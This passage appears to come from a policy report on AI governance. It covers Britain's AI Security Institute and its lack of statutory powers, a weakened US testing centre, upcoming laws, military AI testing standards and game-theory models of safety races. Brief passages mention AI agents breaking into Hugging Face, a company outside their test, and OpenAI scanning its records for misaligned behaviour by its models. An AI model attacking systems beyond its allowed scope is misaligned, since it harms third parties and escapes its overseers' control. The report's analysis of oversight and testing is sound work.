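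AISI depends on developers' consent for this access. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported British MPs' concern that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite a voluntary agreement at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. AISI's tests of Astra show that access can be very good when a company agrees. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee action if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

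The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has no statutory right to examine models and no power to halt their deployment, companies have no duty to report incidents, and controls on training and internal use are insufficient. Britain has no law for frontier AI (the most capable models). Asked in parliament in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the then technology minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach suits a hospital buying diagnostic software, but it would not have covered the Medicare agent, an internal model with no customers.

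Giving AISI such powers could make developers less frank with its researchers, because the institute could then punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator could reduce the loss of frankness by leaving AISI to do the testing, although companies would still know that AISI's findings might lead to a penalty.

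Prime Minister Andy Burnham has given AI more attention since the committee reported. On 30 November, after AISI briefed him on the risks by letter, he told MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20, a group of large economies, meets in Miami in December. Burnham also wants independent experts to check how developers manage risk. For now, he is asking companies to cooperate, so AISI's legal position has not changed.

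### America's smaller centre

The United States has the leading developers but a much smaller testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April, the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

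Two former officials told the agency that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down awkward findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

CAISSI's $10 million budget is small beside what developers spend. In the week before its Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search its records for misaligned behaviour, according to Information Age. CAISSI's budget would pay for less than three weeks of that review. A state can spend less than a developer because it can test selectively and make companies pay for audits, but it needs to know when a company's evidence is weak, and that is becoming harder. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated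 Press that there is still no standard test of how safely agents act in the real world. An agent that books the right flight may have made a serious mistake on the way, and only someone who examines every step will notice. Government testers therefore need detailed records as well as the finished model.

### When the laws take effect

The main rules arrive over about two years.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Date |
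|---|---|---|
| European Union | Power to enforce rules for general-purpose AI models | August 2026 |
| United States | White House Accord, voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia | Bill on incident reporting and an AI regulator | Planned for 2027 |
| European Union | Duties for high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
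| Illinois | Audits of frontier developers | From 2028 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill | No date |

The EU has the strongest powers already in force. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are ones people can use for many different tasks. The European Commission can evaluate these models, demand documents from their developers and impose fines. But the EU has postponed duties on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and on AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It delayed the duties for sensitive uses by 16 months, from August 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow 16-fold during that delay. This growth matters less here than for a law on frontier models, because even an AI system with modest abilities can treat job applicants unfairly. Still, applicants will go without the promised protection during the delay.

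The White House Accord came much faster. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though the accord left open the possibility of regulation. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

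The Accord may still do some good. An auditor who starts work in 2026 can find faults that a compulsory audit in 2028 would find too late, and companies that have publicly promised audits will find it awkward to refuse them. But the promise is weakest when an auditor wants to delay a valuable model and its developer wants to release it, which is when a government would most need the promise to hold.

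A federal law could go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The separate AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down. But the commerce secretary could make little use of the power to suspend development without experts who can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and CAISSI is hardly ready for that.

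Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original 269-page proposal touched the work of as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, the proposal would override state laws on how developers build models. If a weak federal law replaced the laws of New York and Illinois, developers could face less oversight than if Congress had done nothing.

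### What the new US Congress can change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

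Democrats do not all agree on how to regulate AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* covers proposals ranging from federal technical standards to bank-style charters for AI companies. It describes bipartisan measures such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as more likely to pass than purely Democratic bills, though Trump's administration has opposed binding safety requirements. Lawmakers also disagree over who would write the laws. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

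Congress can inform the government sooner than it can change the law. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and question executives under oath. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request, but they will gain subpoena power in January.

Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that Congress can also influence agencies through their budgets, even if it cannot override a veto. Extra funding for CAISSI could begin to repair American testing capacity well before any new safety law took effect. The money would not secure the centre's independence, which WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask about (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

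### Does regulation cost a country its lead?

The Trump administration's main objection to AI regulation is that a country that slows its own developers may lose to one that does not. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration justified an executive order against state AI laws partly by the need to compete with China. Supporters of an earlier attempt to block state AI laws made the same argument, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025), but the Senate rejected that attempt by 99 votes to 1.

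Audits and safety tests take time, which a rival may use to catch up. The country with the strongest AI may gain military and economic advantages, and can do more to shape the rules that others follow. A country that falls behind may have to rely on foreign companies whose decisions it cannot control. A House of Lords committee had this in mind when it warned Britain against a narrow focus on AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

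How much a rule shortens a developer's lead depends on how the rival catches up. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of a Chinese one and a new rule delays each American release by three months. If the Chinese company is developing the same ability independently, the American lead shrinks to five months. If it can only copy the American model, and needs eight months after release to do so, the lead remains eight months because the copy also arrives three months later. A real rival does some of each, so the rule would probably shorten the lead by between zero and three months.

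A short lead makes the objection stronger in one respect. If the independent rival is only two months behind, a three-month delay puts it a month ahead. Anyone who believes being first is decisive will then consider even a short safety review dangerous.

The law professor Gilad Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from short leads. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief assumes that a lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that moving faster without them improves national security. He disputes the first assumption by citing figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. If a rival can match an advance within months, a government that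 deregulates to get there sooner gives up permanent safeguards for a brief lead.

The figures support Abiri only up to a point. They predate the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025 onwards, and a small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in real work. If AI speeds up AI research enough, even a two-month lead could grow and matter a great deal, because the country in front would use its better models to build the next ones. Abiri's case is weaker if that happens than if rivals keep catching up.

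He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, and says that well-designed rules often help companies innovate. His argument does not need such a strong claim. A research review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and small effects would be enough to support his argument. But carmakers can measure exhaust fumes, whereas AI developers are still arguing about how to measure danger, so a badly designed AI test could cause long delays without making anyone safer.

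How much regulation slows a developer also depends on the rule. A duty to report a breach within 48 hours would barely slow one, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. Keeping a tested way to shut down a model would probably cause little delay too. A compulsory review before each release could take months. The fear of losing a lead deserves a serious answer for rules like that, but it is a poor reason to reject all regulation.

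On security, Abiri argues that rivals and criminals soon obtain whatever a careless developer builds, so weak domestic rules give them dangerous tools. This argument also depends on fast copying, which limits what regulation in one country can achieve. Even if Britain regulated every developer on its soil, it could still face a dangerous model from abroad. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that these are difficult to control once released.

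Governments can also try to slow the copying. After accusations that a large Nvidia customer had helped supply restricted chips to China, members of both US parties called for tighter export controls in the year-end defence bill. If such controls worked, an American lead would last longer, and the United States could use part of that time for testing or all of it to develop AI faster.

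## Are armed forces fielding AI before they can test it?

When an army adopts AI, its government is the customer, the user and the regulator. No outside body can order the army to wait, so safety depends heavily on the army's own testing. The United States publishes more of its rules than most countries do. Those rules are demanding for weapons that choose their own targets but much looser for software that advises people on what to attack.

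### From requirement to service

Planners first specify what a new weapon must do, such as how far it must fly and how often it must hit its target. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the design meets those requirements. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. Officials then decide whether to approve it, and the armed forces monitor it in service for faults the tests missed.

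Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies these stages to autonomy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires realistic testing of both against opponents who adapt.

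Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (entering operational use). Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures. A substantially different algorithm, mission or set of targets requires a new review. These rules come from the 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update that text by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year.

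The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and requires unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit, to be rare enough to be acceptable. It does not specify a maximum failure rate or how many trials are enough. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

### Why learned systems are harder to test

A machine-learning system learns to recognise tanks from examples rather than from a rule that someone wrote, so engineers cannot simply read the code to find out where it will fail. If the examples came from deserts in summer, the system may do badly in snow, or it may do well in snow and fail in fog. Testers have to try each condition, and a war will produce some they did not think of.

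An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions that cause failure. Suppose a system misreads one image in 1,000. An opponent who discovers what those images have in common, perhaps a pattern of paint or a certain camera angle, may be able to make the system fail nearly every time. The average failure rate in testing is then a poor predictor of the failure rate in battle.

Updates also make earlier test results less reliable, because retraining a system to fix one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that developers can reprogram a system rapidly. This is sensible because troops need faults fixed quickly, but frequent changes to a weapon also require repeated testing.

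The hardest condition to reproduce in testing is an encounter between two sides' systems, because neither side can test with the other's. In a harmless commercial example from 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed a biology book above $23 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other charged slightly less than the first, so the price rose by about 27% each round. Either seller could have tested its own program thoroughly and found that it worked. Two patrol drones that both respond to an approaching aircraft by moving closer could escalate in a similar way.

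### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a weapon fails with unknown probability *p* each time it is used, and it completes *n* independent trials without failing. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
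|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

Now suppose the developer updates the software every month and the testers can run 200 trials between updates. Even if the weapon passes every trial, the results support only an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. If the armed forces then use it 1,000 times, they cannot rule out about 15 failures. A weapon that fails once in every 100 uses has a 13% chance of passing all 200 trials. After 15 months the testers will have run 3,000 trials, but they can combine the results only if the updates left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

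Engineers have some reason to combine test results from different software versions. If an update changes only the battery controls, they need not repeat every test of target recognition. This is easier to justify when the software consists of separate parts than when one large neural network performs most of the functions.

A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight, and the directive encourages automated testing for software changes. But the resulting bound is on failures in the simulator, and it applies to the battlefield only as far as the simulator reproduces real conditions, including the enemy's actions. The formula also assumes independent trials, and flying the same route 200 times provides much less evidence than flying 200 different routes.

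### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, the US Army went to war with an automated weapon that had a known fault. Patriot, an air-defence system, uses radar and software to classify incoming objects, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

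The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the same weakness had already appeared in many training exercises. Testing had also exposed the fault, but nobody had made sure it was fixed before the war. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the army had trained crews to trust the software.

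The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. An error that happens once in a million observations is therefore likely to happen several times. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a rate higher than one in a million would take three million trials without an error.

Patriot's software followed rules that people had written, so the shootdowns are not evidence about machine learning. Commanders also had a good reason to deploy the system, which intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles during the same campaign. But the shootdowns are relevant to Directive 3000.09, which exempts supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend a base or ship against sudden attacks and select only equipment as targets. Those weapons still need testing. The exemption is reasonable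 as long as the software can tell a missile from a crewed aircraft, which Patriot's software failed to do.

### Fewer testers and faster fielding

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the people who judge a weapon would not work for the people who buy it. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes and, under Directive 3000.09, decides when changed software needs further testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous government staff, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Operational testing continued because the army, navy and air force have their own testers, but fewer people can now contradict a service that wants its own weapon approved.

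In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for new commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In 30 days, METR can measure a model's time horizon and testers can perhaps run a few hundred trials of one military use, but there isn't time to test the many uses that soldiers will find for a general-purpose model.

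NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It gave officials 120 days both to submit standard methods for testing AI and to change purchasing procedures so that new models arrive faster. The government was therefore speeding up its purchases while it was still working out how to test the models.

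The largest change came on 30 September, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the Pentagon will test systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat" and expand those that do well. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official memo sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the laws the command needs.

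The project's leaders present their approach as stricter than the old one. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that weak ones will be cut. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

Combat is a realistic test, with an enemy who is trying to cause failures, but it is a poor place to count those failures. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle may destroy the evidence of its mistake, and troops under fire do not keep careful records. They can quickly learn that a drone is easy to jam or that its range is too short. They are much less likely to notice a one-in-1,000 error in choosing targets, and people may die each time that error occurs.

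The new arrangements could also make testing less independent. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Keeping testers close to users should speed up repairs, but a command meant to field autonomous systems has an interest in judging them ready.

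### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may decide that a model is not ready for a military use. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

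Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to power them. There is good reason to take his warning seriously, because the company knows better than any customer how its models fail.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument that an elected government answers for how a country fights, and that troops could die if a supplier withdrew or altered a system mid-war. NSPM-11 now requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without government approval. But the government's right to decide does not make the model more reliable. If suppliers may not set limits, the quality of military testing matters more, because testing has to catch problems that a supplier's refusal would have prevented.

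Other suppliers may have learned not to voice their doubts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* highlights NSPM-11's requirement that agencies terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Warning of a fault does not violate those policies, but a company might worry that refusing to supply a model until the fault is fixed would.

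### How safe is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the safety standard itself has dropped. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), starts from the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year per 10,000 people, and suggested a design target of one per 100 million. Khlaaf and West say elected representatives, regulators and experts settled such thresholds in the United States, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

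No society has yet decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set looser standards of their own and justified them by citing competition with China. Terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" have changed meaning, so a model can appear to have passed the scrutiny that engineers apply to a nuclear reactor when it has not. Khlaaf and West believe this will weaken the armed forces, because enemies will exploit the faults that those standards miss.

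They are persuasive about the missing threshold. The 3/*n* rule can show what 200 trials prove, but not whether a 1.5% failure rate is acceptable. They are less persuasive when they blame technologists, since Directive 3000.09 came from Pentagon officials and also doesn't specify an acceptable rate. They reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on the comparison alone, but commanders still need to know if soldiers misidentify targets more often than a machine does in the same conditions.

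The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them, which is harder with general-purpose models. A target-recognition system has such a use, but an officer may ask the same chatbot to summarise an intercepted message and to compare plans of attack. Good results on the first task are weak evidence of how well it will do the second.

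### When AI advises the commander

Armed forces already use advisory AI systems widely. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses neural networks to find and classify possible targets in surveillance data. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which help select targets from satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon is fired.

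A person still approves the attack, but approval can become a formality. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions, although checks had found about 10% of them to be wrong. The Israeli military denied that Lavender produced lists of people to attack and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, about 100 of every 1,000 suggestions would be wrong, and reviewers who caught half of those mistakes, which would be hard in 20 seconds, would still approve about 50.

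Testing the software alone cannot show how many of its mistakes officers would miss. Testers would need to insert known errors into realistic recommendations, give officers the time they would have in battle and count how many errors they reject. Even then, the rate of missed mistakes in war might stay unknown, because intelligence agencies often never learn whether a person they identified was a fighter.

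Directive 3000.09 covers little of this. It applies only to weapon systems, and it counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target, even if software suggested it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would bring advisory software under the testing rules. The definition would have to be narrow, or a program that schedules fuel deliveries could need the same review as one that picks targets.

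Officers also need to keep the skills to spot a bad recommendation. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential fighting skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the draft's rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

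### China's doubts

Mishra and colleagues report that in 2020 China officially made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of its programme to modernise its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies, so a Chinese developer would find it hard to sustain a public dispute like Anthropic's.

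Chinese military experts are less confident about AI than China's plans for it suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Their writers, who included PLA officers and defence researchers, worried about scarce military data, inadequate testing and systems too opaque for operators to trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data for training or checking its systems. The *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, has argued that AI should carry out plans made by humans.

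These doubts count against the White House's claim in NSPM-11 that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", because they show that some Chinese specialists care about reliability. But a journal article may be written to win research money, and it does not show what a commander would do in a crisis. In a 2022 paper to the United Nations, China called for military AI to be safe and controllable, but Mishra and colleagues say China has not adopted formal principles like the Pentagon's. Although outsiders know a good deal about what PLA authors fear, they know very little about the tests that a Chinese weapon has to pass.

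### The case for moving faster

Commanders have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, since a drone that attacks the wrong side may kill their troops. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Restraint is visible in practice too. Just Security describes drones made by the American company Anduril that could reportedly complete a mission alone, but whose operators still make the final decision to attack. It found no reports that the United States had authorised fully autonomous offensive weapons.

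The Pentagon has also tightened some rules while loosening others. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September treats all AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve AI-written changes to any function that affects safety or security.

Ordinary procurement is often too slow for a war in which both sides constantly change their drones, and troops who face those drones cannot wait years for a defence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes an effort to shorten the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons.

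Suppose that an interceptor would save ten lives a month and that testers can run 200 trials a month. Completing 3,000 trials without a failure would take 15 months, and fielding the interceptor during that time would save 150 lives. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the extra testing finds faults that would have killed more than 150 people. For a simple interceptor in an active war, it may well not. An army can then sensibly field the weapon early in a limited role, keep aircraft away from it and continue testing.

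The argument from urgency is weaker in peacetime, when waiting leads to few deaths, and for a system whose worst failure could start or widen a war. A delay of fifteen months then seems minor compared with the risk. Urgency supports early use of particular defences that troops need at once, but it lends much less support to a general rule that every command should have the newest model within 30 days.

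### Uses that escape the usual checks

Slow procurement and cautious commanders restrain AI most in expensive weapons that the armed forces buy in the usual way. Several other military uses of AI avoid some or all of the formal checks.

| Use | Gap in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Autonomous cyber operations | The directive excludes them |
| Software that suggests targets | It may not count as a weapon system |
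| Armed drones operated by the CIA | The directive covers only the Defense Department |
| Autonomous weapons for an urgent military need | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review |

The waiver covers only the senior review, so a weapon fielded urgently must still legally meet the separate testing requirements. But senior officials no longer have to check whether the testing was good enough. Human Rights Watch (2023), which points out the gap for the CIA, has urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

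Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber operations, so its requirements for realistic testing and repeated approval do not apply to military AI agents used in them, though other Pentagon rules may. This exclusion looks more serious after the break-in at Hugging Face, where AI agents attacked a company that was not part of their test. A military agent could make the same kind of mistake in a foreign network, and the victim might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack.

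Software also spreads without the delays that come with hardware. A new drone needs a factory, spare parts and trained crews, and preparing these gives testers time to find faults. A new version of an advisory model can reach every headquarters on the same day, along with any faults it has.

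## Why would a state deploy AI it believes is unsafe?

A government may know that its tests are incomplete and still field an AI system, because it expects a rival to field one first. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that a country has less to fear from falling behind in AI than from "the perception of a race", which could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems even if that perception is mistaken. A race here means a competition in which each side gains by being first and can move faster by taking less care.

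A government's false belief that its rival has stopped testing AI properly can come true. If the government cuts its own tests to keep up, the rival has real evidence of a race and a good reason to cut its tests too.

### Rivalry without an arms race

Scharre later rejected the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which rivals are in an arms race if competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year normal and growth above 10% an arms race. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget. Scharre also compares AI to electricity, because most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons.

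The spending figure is old, and spending is a poor guide to this danger because skipping tests saves money. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its enemy may feel forced to do the same. Neither gains an advantage, and both have less control over how a war escalates or ends.

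Pressure to field a weapon quickly can also shorten its testing. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 US service members. Because of schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in which 19 of the 30 died. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. That deadline came from a budget, so the case shows the effects of schedule pressure but not how often rivalry causes it. Slow procurement does not ensure that testing comes before production. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

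Scharre points out that nobody at the Pentagon knowingly accepted the 30 deaths that the Osprey would cause. Accident rates for a new technology are unknown, and an organisation in a hurry may persuade itself that they are low. Much unsafe deployment could therefore come from officials who believe a system is safe enough. It is harder to explain why a state would deploy a system it believes is dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers an explanation.

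### How much safety a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

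A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader's capability is greater by *D*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than *D* below the leader's, so the most it can get by winning is just under *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back when

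*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing. That level is its lead divided by the enmity, *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses safety of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, it chooses safety of 0.5.

At an enmity of 0.4, a leader that tried to be more careful would lose. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6 and get a payoff of almost 0.6, compared with 0.48 if it let the leader win. The leader would therefore have to reduce its safety to 0.5, where the follower gets 0.3 whether it wins or loses and gains nothing by cutting corners further.

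The leader thus takes a 50% risk that it would rather avoid, because if it were more careful, a less careful rival would win. The risk is greater when the lead is small. If the teams are level, *D* is 0 and the winner takes no precautions, even if there is only slight enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and everyone knows them, two teams in their model have a 67% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and a 35% chance at 0.4. Five teams at an enmity of 1 have an 83% chance, because the best two of five are usually closer in capability. The risk is lower if skimping on safety saves little time or, more surprisingly, if teams know less about each other's capabilities.

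### When the laggard gambles

In that model the follower only threatens to cut corners, and the leader always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies states that can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. It finds that the follower sometimes deploys first.

Whether a state that is behind its rival deploys AI it believes is unsafe depends on how hostile the two are and how far behind it is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, it leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it gambles on gaining an advantage by cutting corners on safety. Similarly, an ice hockey team that is one goal down near the end may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which would make little sense if the scores were level and would be hopeless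 if it were six goals down.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk between very hostile rivals falls if the laggard catches up. A state that has caught up has less need to gamble, so waiting becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that evenly matched teams take no precautions is compatible with this, because teams in their model choose once and cannot wait for more knowledge.

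The result complicates policies meant to hold a rival back, such as export controls on chips. Controls that leave a hostile rival slightly behind could encourage it to deploy AI it does not yet understand, while controls that leave a rival far behind may keep it from taking that risk.

### When safety work backfires

Stafford and colleagues also examine risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety improvement has made each risky act less dangerous. This can reduce or even reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies.

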